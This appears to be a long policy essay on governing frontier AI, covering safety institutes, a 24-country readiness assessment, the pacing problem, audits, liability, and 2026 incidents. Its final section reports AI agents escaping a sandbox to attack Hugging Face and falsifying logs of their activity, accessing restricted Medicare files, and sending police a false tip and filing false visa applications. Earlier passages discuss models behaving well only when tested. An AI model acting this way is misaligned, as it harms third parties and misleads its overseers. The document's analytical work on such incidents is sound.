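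The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) explains that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when it and the company disagree about a model's safety. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release. The institute could discover that the water model was dangerous and warn both the developer and ministers, and the developer could still release it.

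Under voluntary access, a company may show more to a tester who cannot punish it, and the committee wants to protect that cooperation. But the company can also end it, so the institute has a reason not to offend the company. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

The institute may soon gain more power. In an earlier reply to a parliamentary committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, but with the aim of strengthening its voluntary role. In October 2026 ministers proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would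 go beyond voluntary cooperation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later the committee still listed the lack of a power to demand access among the ten gaps. Such a power would also be hard to use, because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British courts.

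The American equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A June 2026 executive order gives national security agencies the main role in judging models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a classified threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive them. Developers join voluntarily, so the order does not let officials forbid a release.

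### A fast government with no independent check

Now suppose the White House had excellent testers and could withdraw any model within a day. Two weeks before an election, it withdraws one and says the evidence is secret. It may have done so because the model could attack water plants, or because the model answered questions about the president's record too frankly. Nobody outside the White House could tell which, or correct the testers if they had made a mistake.

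The American arrangements already share some of this weakness but lack comparable power. Officials at the Commerce Department center, nominally an independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold for dangerous models and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch errors. Outsiders also cannot check the August testing framework, because the White House has kept it private.

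There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. Elected leaders also have a right to direct the agencies under them. But neither reason rules out an outside assessor with a security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using existing government-funded research centers that do not depend on AI developers for money.

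### Twenty-four countries

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which assesses how well countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. The organization, based in Beijing, grew out of an annual conference that the Chinese government launched in 2014. Qiao and Zeng, from Beijing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the University of Cambridge, led the work. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which all have a stake in how governments regulate AI, as well as the British Standards Institution and the safety group SaferAI.

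The assessment covers 13 high-income countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. It also covers eight upper-middle-income ones, including China and Brazil, and three poorer ones: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. It divides readiness into six dimensions:

- laws, public bodies and standards
- safety research and the testing of models
- disclosure, incident reporting and outside checks
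- watching for risks and responding to emergencies
- accountability for agents, open models and supply chains
- cooperation with other countries, training and public information

These contain 22 indicators based on 130 yes-or-no facts from public documents. Laws and institutions count if they existed on August 31, 2026, and actions such as investigations count if they took place after the start of 2024.

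Each country gets a tier from S (the highest) to D on each indicator. The tier depends on which facts are true of the country, not on how many. On incident reporting, for example, a country reaches tier A only if it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and a public record of having handled one. A country with the channel alone gets a B. Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements." The assessment does not give countries an overall score or rank.

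Countries have made the most progress with laws, public bodies and standards. About two-thirds have stable arrangements for setting standards, and a similar share have them for monitoring risks. More than half have them for laws and policies. But on at least six of the 22 indicators, fewer than 30% do:

| Capacity | Share of countries with stable arrangements | Part of readiness it mainly affects |
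|---|---|---|
| Controlling how AI is deployed and reducing its risks | About a fifth | Authority |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter | Detecting |
| Defining who is responsible for what | About a quarter | Authority |
| Governing data, supply chains and open models | Under 30% | Authority |
| Settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders | Under 30% | Authority |
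| Sharing risk information and holding exercises with other countries | Under 30% | Recovery |

The capacity to keep registers of AI systems, audit them and spot abnormal behavior is also among the weakest, so its share is probably under 30% too.

High-income countries scored well above the other two groups overall, which scored about the same. The upper-middle-income countries were weakest on accountability and international cooperation, while the poorer countries were weakest on accountability and on safety research and testing. The poorer group's results can't be generalized much beyond its three countries, since a change in one country shifts the group's share on an indicator by a third.

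Public documents cannot show whether a country's testers are competent or whether its officials would stand up to a powerful company. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that a country lacks one, so the results may omit secret arrangements. They may also include arrangements that do little. For example, one of the 130 facts is whether a country has a national AI safety institute, and an institute with no leader and no publications would count the same as an active one.

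On deployment control, no country can reach the top two tiers unless it has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A careful country that has never needed to do so stays in tier B or below, so the figure of one-fifth may be too low. A government that banned a chatbot for criticizing it could meet the requirement, because the score doesn't depend on whether the decision was justified.

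The assessment also does not specify how capable the AI is, so a country would keep its tiers even if models became ten times better at hacking overnight. This makes the assessment much more useful for finding missing arrangements, such as the incident reporting that about three-quarters of the countries need to build or improve, than for judging whether existing arrangements would be enough.

### Technological adolescence

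Amodei doubts whether society is mature enough to use AI, which is a broader version of the same worry. The idea comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who used "technological adolescence" for the period when a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned how to avoid it. Sagan was thinking mainly of nuclear weapons. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he wrote that people had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise." Amodei begins *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived this period.

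The argument has five premises:

1. Some technologies let a society do itself irreparable harm.
2. That power can grow faster than the ability to use it safely.
3. A society that remains in this condition for long enough will probably suffer a disaster.
4. AI is about to add a great deal of such power quickly.
5. Existing institutions are not able to handle it.

If all five are true, society has to slow the growth of the power, improve its institutions quickly or accept a serious risk.

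The first premise has been hard to deny since 1945. The second is only that power can grow faster than the ability to control it, and control sometimes catches up. The number of nuclear warheads in the world, for example, has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000 now.

The third premise depends on how the yearly risk of disaster changes over time. If the risk stays at 1% a year, a society has a 37% chance of getting through a century and almost no chance of getting through a thousand years. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the society has about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. A society doesn't need to be mature at the start as long as it keeps making itself safer, so the argument applies most strongly to one that has stopped learning how to do so.

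Amodei accepts the fourth premise but does not assert the fifth. The 24-country assessment supports the narrower claim that most governments lack particular abilities they would need.

Some critics reply that no society was ever mature before a new technology arrived. Boilers on American steamboats exploded for decades before Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, yet few people would now say the country should have waited for good inspectors before building steamboats. This is a fair objection to requiring every institution to be in place before a technology is allowed. But the country survived the explosions and could learn from them. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison for the worst AI risks. The United States and the Soviet Union did not set up a direct line between their leaders until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They survived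 without one, but that doesn't show that going without it was safe.

A related objection is that maturity comes from practice. Regulators cannot learn to handle AI agents by reading about them, and a country that kept AI out until it was ready would never become ready. This is true of most skills, and it is a good reason to deploy weaker models before stronger ones. But people learn from mistakes only if they find out about them. If a hospital's AI system nearly gives a patient the wrong drug, a hospital in another country can learn from the near miss only if somebody reports it. Practice also takes time. If officials need a year to learn from one generation of models and the next arrives after five months, they will fall further behind with each release.

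The third objection is that there is no neutral judge of maturity. Powerful people have often used the idea to keep power for themselves. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under foreign rule on the grounds that their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves." The United Nations declared in 1960 that inadequate preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. A developer who calls society immature may likewise conclude that a careful company should control the technology, and a government may conclude that the state should control it instead.

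The objection is a good reason to distrust sweeping judgments of whole societies. It applies less to specific questions, such as whether a British regulator can stop a release, because even people who distrust one another can check the answer. Someone still has to choose the questions, and the Beijing assessment covers laws and standards at length but includes little on whether regulators are free from political pressure. The best remedy is for several bodies with different interests to publish their own lists of questions.

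### Whether people can govern what they cannot understand

Institutions might fail however well governments design them, according to an argument from political theory. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that theories of government implicitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The philosopher John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the reasons for the laws they live under. Joseph Raz thought people could accept an authority whose reasoning they did not understand, but only if they could judge its record. A central bank can realistically meet both requirements. Most voters cannot follow its models, but they notice when prices rise, and they can ask another economist.

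In Rost's main example, the AI system is the one governing. It is far more capable than people, who have given it limited authority over some area of public life. Rost judges this arrangement on six tests: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct the system or shut it down, whether they can contest its power, whether its role stays limited, and how well it withstands stress. Rost finds that it fails four. Better design might fix the failures to limit the system's role and withstand stress. The other two would require new political theory, because citizens could not follow the system's reasons and, with no effective way to contest its power, would be at the mercy of even a benevolent system.

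The argument also applies when people do the governing. A legislature can delegate work to an agency because it can monitor the agency, judge the results and take the power back. If an AI system understands the legislature far better than the legislature understands the system, monitoring it becomes much harder.

But governing doesn't usually require understanding how the governed think. A city can license taxi drivers without knowing how they remember the streets, as long as it can count crashes and take licenses away. It could control an AI system in a similar way, by limiting what the system can reach and switching it off if the results are bad. A reliable off switch would pass one of Rost's own tests, which requires that shutting the system down not take more ability than the people in charge have.

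This reply works when results are visible and mistakes are small enough to survive, but it is weaker when the system can influence the evidence. For example, a model that recognizes tests could behave well only during them. An off switch is also of little use if people don't realize they need to use it. Other AI systems could help watch for trouble, and Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly oversaw stronger models. Partial oversight might be enough for a bookkeeping program, but probably not for one that runs a power grid.

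Rost considers a system that is better than every human institution at every task, which no government yet faces. Rost's other finding matters sooner, because it concerns checks that rely on the same knowledge. Suppose a dangerous model must pass review by an auditor, a court and a legislative committee, each of which misses one danger in ten. If they judge independently, all three miss the same danger only once in a thousand cases. If they all rely on one laboratory's report, and the laboratory misses one danger in ten, all three will miss at least one in ten. A government with one good testing laboratory would therefore gain more from a second, with its own staff and its own access to the models, than from another committee that reads the first laboratory's reports.

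## Whether law can keep pace with AI

A government can have excellent testers and still lack a law that lets it act on their results in time. Two separate problems make such a law hard to write, though people often treat them as one.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car. The commission could have influenced the car's development easily, but it thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

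The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and two co-editors helped establish the term with a 2011 book.

A legislature that could pass a law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma. In early 2023 it might have passed a strict law on chatbots that invent facts but left out agents that break out of test environments, because hardly anyone was thinking about such agents. If it had waited until 2026, it would have known about them, but some businesses and public agencies would already have depended on them. Faster lawmaking therefore encourages legislators to act when they know least.

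### Counting doublings

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during the *t* months it takes to make a law.

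The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on April 21, 2021, and it came into force on August 1, 2024, a little over 39 months later. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53 on January 7, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. As introduced, the bill did not require the largest AI companies to disclose their safety practices. Wiener added that requirement on July 9, according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and it took effect less than six months later.

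| | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, proposal to force** | 39 | 11 | About 2,000 times | About 50 times |
| **SB 53, introduction to effect** | 12 | 3.3 | About 10 times | About 3 times |
| **SB 53, frontier rules only** | 6 | 1.6 | About 3 times | Less than 2 times |

The last column is closer to the truth for the AI Act, because METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the recent rate, a model that could do one-minute tasks when the Commission proposed the act would have had a successor doing 33-hour tasks by the time the act came into force, but progress was much slower than that.

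The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. This supports the trend, but over 39 months a 10% error in the doubling time would change the factor of 2,000 to about 1,000 or about 4,500.

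The doublings also don't represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) compares 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times what they could handle at Google.

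The most important limitation is that task length doesn't measure risk. A five-minute answer from a model could help someone make a nerve agent, while the equivalent of 40 hours of work on a bakery's accounts could endanger nobody. For lawmakers, it matters more how often AI becomes dangerous in a way their draft law doesn't cover, which could happen several times in one year or not at all in three years.

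### What took the time

AI has outpaced the EU's AI Act at least once. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few practices and setting strict requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. A model that can both screen applicants and write software did not fit this scheme. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models.

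The slow procedure helped in this case. If the EU had finished the AI Act in the summer of 2022, the law would have had no specific rules for the models that mattered most, and lawmakers would have had to start again. But they were lucky that ChatGPT appeared before the final vote.

The AI Act's rules apply in stages after its entry into force. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows that the rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The last rules on high-risk systems will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. Missing technical standards explain part of the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to work out what the high-risk rules should mean in practice. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026.

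The AI Act proved easier to amend than the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had predicted in *The closing window for AI governance*. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval about seven months later, at the end of June. The amendments include a ban, effective in December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

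They also postponed the high-risk rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the act demands too much, so enforcing it sooner would not satisfy her. Still, the episode is weak evidence that Europe can keep up with AI, because it is easier to agree quickly when the agreement gives everyone longer to comply.

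SB 53 passed quickly partly because California had already debated a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations Wiener used for SB 53. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost two years to pass a law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it, and traded away provisions on safety and liability.

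New York and Illinois could learn from California, which enacted its law first. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, compares the three states' laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most of the delay in California came from disagreement over what the law should require, which would take time to settle even if AI stopped advancing.

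### Whether audits weaken as models improve

Some people who study AI governance argue that the tools of government become less effective as AI becomes more capable. If they are right, even a law passed on time would achieve less each year.

An audit of what a model can do has four stages, and each gets harder as the model improves:

1. **Deciding what to look for.** An agent that can take any of ten actions at each step has 1,000 possible three-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the longer ones, so they concentrate on dangers they can already imagine.
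2. **Building tests that are hard enough.** Suppose an auditor pays five professionals $100 an hour to do each of 100 tasks, to learn how long the tasks take people. That costs $25,000 if the tasks take half an hour and $1.5 million if they take 30 hours.
3. **Running the tests.** METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluator attempts each task six times and has people check suspicious successes for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.
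4. **Telling people the result.** The details that would convince an outsider may also help a competitor, so a company has more reason to keep them private.

METR has had trouble at the second stage. It had measured how long people needed for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the set it released in January 2026, and had to estimate the rest. The following month it put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly too easy to separate the best models. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so if a law had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether it applied to the model.

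The fourth stage caused difficulties in the autumn. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That aim is reasonable, and it may even be good for safety, since competition can make companies less careful. Readers still have to trust METR about evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

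These problems are serious but don't make audits useless. METR built harder tasks, and by November it reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on them. Auditors can use AI to write and check tests, but they then depend partly on systems like the ones they are examining.

Auditors can also examine the company instead of the model. If a developer promises that its agents cannot reach the internet during tests, an engineer can inspect the network connections and try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. This takes about as long for a highly capable agent as for a mediocre one, although the more capable agent may find a route that the engineer missed. A model's capability therefore matters most for audits that try to predict everything it might do, and less for audits of access controls, logs and off switches.

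### Whether liability weakens too

Liability means that whoever wrongfully causes harm has to pay for it. In a hypothetical case, a clinic buys a scheduling agent from a software company, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The agent exchanges messages with an insurer's agent about whether the insurer will pay for a patient's scan. The request is lost between the two agents, and a doctor finds the patient's cancer eight months late.

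To win a negligence case, the patient has to show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach harmed her. She first has to discover that there was a request. Then she has to choose between suing the clinic, the software company, the developer and the insurer, each of which may blame the others. If the model had been on sale for only six weeks, there may be no normal practice to compare the developer's conduct with. Finally, she has to prove that if the agents had worked properly, the scan would have happened and would have made a difference.

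More capable agents take on longer jobs with more steps, which makes the chain of events harder to prove. If someone has a 90% chance of proving each link, and the links are independent, they have a 73% chance of proving a chain of three links and a 35% chance of proving a chain of ten.

But courts have already dealt with harm involving long chains of people, or agents who know more than their employers. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of a surgeon it employs, even if nobody in its management understands surgery. Where the law imposes strict liability, as it often does for defective products, the victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Some courts let a victim collect full compensation from any of several wrongdoers, who then divide the cost among themselves. AI agents may also be easier to investigate than people, since a company can record every message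 they send.

Greater AI capability therefore weakens liability less directly than it weakens audits. A legislature could fix much of the problem with liability by requiring companies to keep records and deciding in advance who pays for harm. But it cannot make a company pay more than the company has, and this limit matters more if more capable models can do more damage.

### Studies that arrive late

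Lawmakers need evidence before they can write good rules, but careful research takes time. A university team might need three months to recruit people for a study of chatbots and mental health, six months to follow them and another six to get the results through peer review. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after its predecessor. At that pace, the company would have released six newer models by the time the study came out, and could say the researchers had tested a product it no longer recommended.

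Even quick research goes out of date. The 2026 experiments on hidden advertising and sales pressure tested models such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and by the autumn OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2. METR has limited capacity and doesn't test every notable release. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14, and by early March the ones for software engineering already seemed much too conservative to her.

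Old studies remain useful when their findings concern people or incentives. In one study, labels on sponsored books failed to protect readers from a persuasive chatbot. Readers haven't changed since then, though a newer chatbot may persuade them more effectively. Findings about what one model refuses to do become outdated much faster. For findings of this kind, lawmakers could require a test of each new model before its release instead of waiting for someone to study it afterward.

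Late evidence also makes it tempting to demand proof that nobody could supply in time. A company that opposes a rule can fairly object that the evidence concerns an older model, but it can raise the same objection every year, and legislators who always accept it will never act.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that institutions have more time than the doubling figures suggest. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

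Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI ability, turning it into a useful product, and spreading that product through the economy. The speed of the last two stages is limited by how quickly people and organizations can adapt. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals, partly because of existing rules. If so, regulators can watch the early users and correct problems before everyone depends on the technology.

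By late 2026 the evidence on adoption was mixed. OpenAI says the weekly audience for its ads is well over a billion people, and that audience has grown far faster than electricity use ever did. But asking a chatbot for recipes changes society much less than letting an agent run a pharmacy, and organizations are still slow to make the larger kind of change. The school system that wanted to screen children's growth from photographs, for example, took much longer to arrange data collection across its schools than to start developing a model.

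Capabilities have improved faster than a skeptic would have expected, but unevenly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This supports the view that agents with long time horizons on software tests can't necessarily do whole jobs.

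Slow adoption gives institutions time to deal with harms that come from widespread use, such as lost jobs or a hospital's overreliance on a faulty system. It gives them much less protection from harms that need only one user or none. One person with a stolen model could start an epidemic before most businesses had adopted AI. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. Frontier developers also adopt their own models first, so AI can speed up AI research long before it changes ordinary office work.

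Kapoor and colleagues think society should act even if AI adoption is slow. They see institutions as a source of stability but in need of serious reform, and they want society to prepare for failures as well as try to make models safe. They also object to slowing technology down just to protect the status quo, such as by resisting self-driving cars. Their position has therefore moved some way from the version critics usually attack, in which society can simply wait.

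### General laws

Much of the law that applies to AI does not mention it. A person who uses a chatbot to trick a pensioner out of her savings has committed fraud, just as if he had written the messages himself. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and judges work out what that means for each new machine. Legislators therefore don't need to foresee every use.

Courts can adapt liability law to new products without new legislation, as New York's highest court did for cars in 1916. Around 1910, Donald MacPherson was injured when a wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and under the old rule a manufacturer was usually liable only to its direct buyers. The court let him recover from Buick anyway, and other states gradually followed. But the ruling came about six years after the accident, and manufacturers in other states waited longer to learn whether they would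 be liable too.

General law also works only if someone can show what happened. The European Commission's *AI Act* argues that existing legislation is insufficient because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. A rejected job applicant may suspect discrimination but have no way to prove it. Criminal law has a different gap. It usually punishes people for what they intended or knowingly risked, so it covers a man who tells an AI agent to hack a hospital, but it is poorly suited to cases where an agent does so on its own initiative while its owner expects it to do something harmless.

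Existing law covers a great deal of misuse and many ordinary accidents. It is less useful for preventing rare disasters, because courts mostly act after someone has been harmed.

### Emergency laws

Legislatures can pass laws within weeks or even days when they have to. In September 2008, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and the president signed the law within two weeks. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020.

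Both laws gave existing institutions money or powers that they broadly knew how to use. An emergency law on frontier AI would be harder to write if the government had no testers and no agreed standard for a safe model. Laws written in haste can also contain lasting mistakes. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and officials later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, a program Congress did not end until 2015.

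The biggest limitation is that legislators need to recognize an emergency. The AI failures of summer 2026 alarmed the White House enough to gather six companies, but the result was a voluntary accord. A bigger disaster might well produce a strict law within days. That would be fast enough for a series of gradually worsening hacking attacks, but too late for an epidemic.

### Rules that leave the details to others

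Legislators can also pass a general rule and let a regulator set and update the details without a new law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. CFG cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model just over the threshold two years later with about a ninth of the calculations, which is well below the threshold. But the Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

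California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This may not delay updates much, because the legislature takes up AI often. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe its second large set of AI bills in two years, including one on independent audits that the governor has already signed. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out SB 53 to affect how the rest of the country and other governments regulate AI.

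In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which left agencies with less freedom than before. Congress can still give a regulator the power to make decisions about AI, but it has to do so clearly, or a company may persuade a court that the regulator exceeded its authority.

Delegation also hands the slow work to another body, which may be no faster. Europe's standards bodies missed both of their deadlines, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked them for standards on general-purpose models. It relies instead on the code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. The code was much quicker to write, but it gives companies less legal certainty, because only developers that meet an official standard can presume that they comply with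 the matching parts of the act.

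## How governments and courts have handled AI incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into a company, took restricted files from a government website and sent the police a false tip. Nobody had asked them to do any of this. The damage was small and no one died, but the incidents are useful tests of institutional readiness because in each one somebody had to notice, tell the authorities and find a law that applied.

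### The break-in at Hugging Face

California sued OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked the site over roughly two and a half days in July, according to the complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents went beyond the test. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI has said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

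Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not link the attack to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI went public on July 21. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement, but no law required it to inform the public.

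The victim was a technology company with staff who monitor its servers. A dental clinic might not have noticed the incident, and would then have depended on OpenAI to discover it and notify the clinic.

### Restricted files on a Medicare website

In June, an OpenAI agent got into restricted files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on September 10, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The company says the agent saw aggregate data and file names but no patient records.

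Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach about two weeks later and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He raised it with Sam Altman and in a speech at the United Nations. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), and the government ordered a forensic investigation.

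Australian law gave Albanese little to use against OpenAI. Organizations in Australia must report serious breaches of personal information, but *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent is not believed to have accessed any personal information. Criminal charges would also be hard to bring, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the breach.

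### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and one of the pages belonged to the police. The tip was marked as spam, but the police were still angry and pointed out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families."

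Anthropic notified Philadelphia police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The next day, the company told the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 false visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department had not processed any of the applications.

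Criminal law was no more use in Philadelphia, since no person knew that the model was sending the police false information.

| Incident | Who found it first | When the authorities heard | Delay | Legal response so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face, July** | Hugging Face | By late July | Less than a month | State subpoena in September, California lawsuit in November |
| **Medicare website, June** | OpenAI | September 10 | 10 to 14 weeks | Forensic investigation by the Australian government |
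| **Philadelphia tip, July 18** | Anthropic | October 7 | 81 days | White House demand that Anthropic disclose the incident and repair any harm |
| **Visa applications, May and August** | Anthropic | October 8 | Over four months for the first, 5 to 10 weeks for the rest | The same White House demand |

No public body found any of these incidents first. The delays include the time a company takes to discover an incident and the time it then takes to report it, and a reporting law can shorten only the second. Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September and told the police within about two weeks, so it was unaware of them for most of the 81 days. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have changed almost nothing in Philadelphia. In Australia, the effect depends on when OpenAI found the breach. A 15-day deadline would have brought the news at least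 eight weeks earlier if OpenAI knew in June, but would have made no difference if it found out in September. In that case, the fault was in how it monitored its agents.

### Why California's reporting law did not apply

California's SB 53 was the first American law to require reports of incidents involving frontier AI. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

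The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

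The hack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the part about deception could apply. That part excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The point is arguable. The agents falsified some records of their own activity, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. But the state would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and its officials did not read the law that way.

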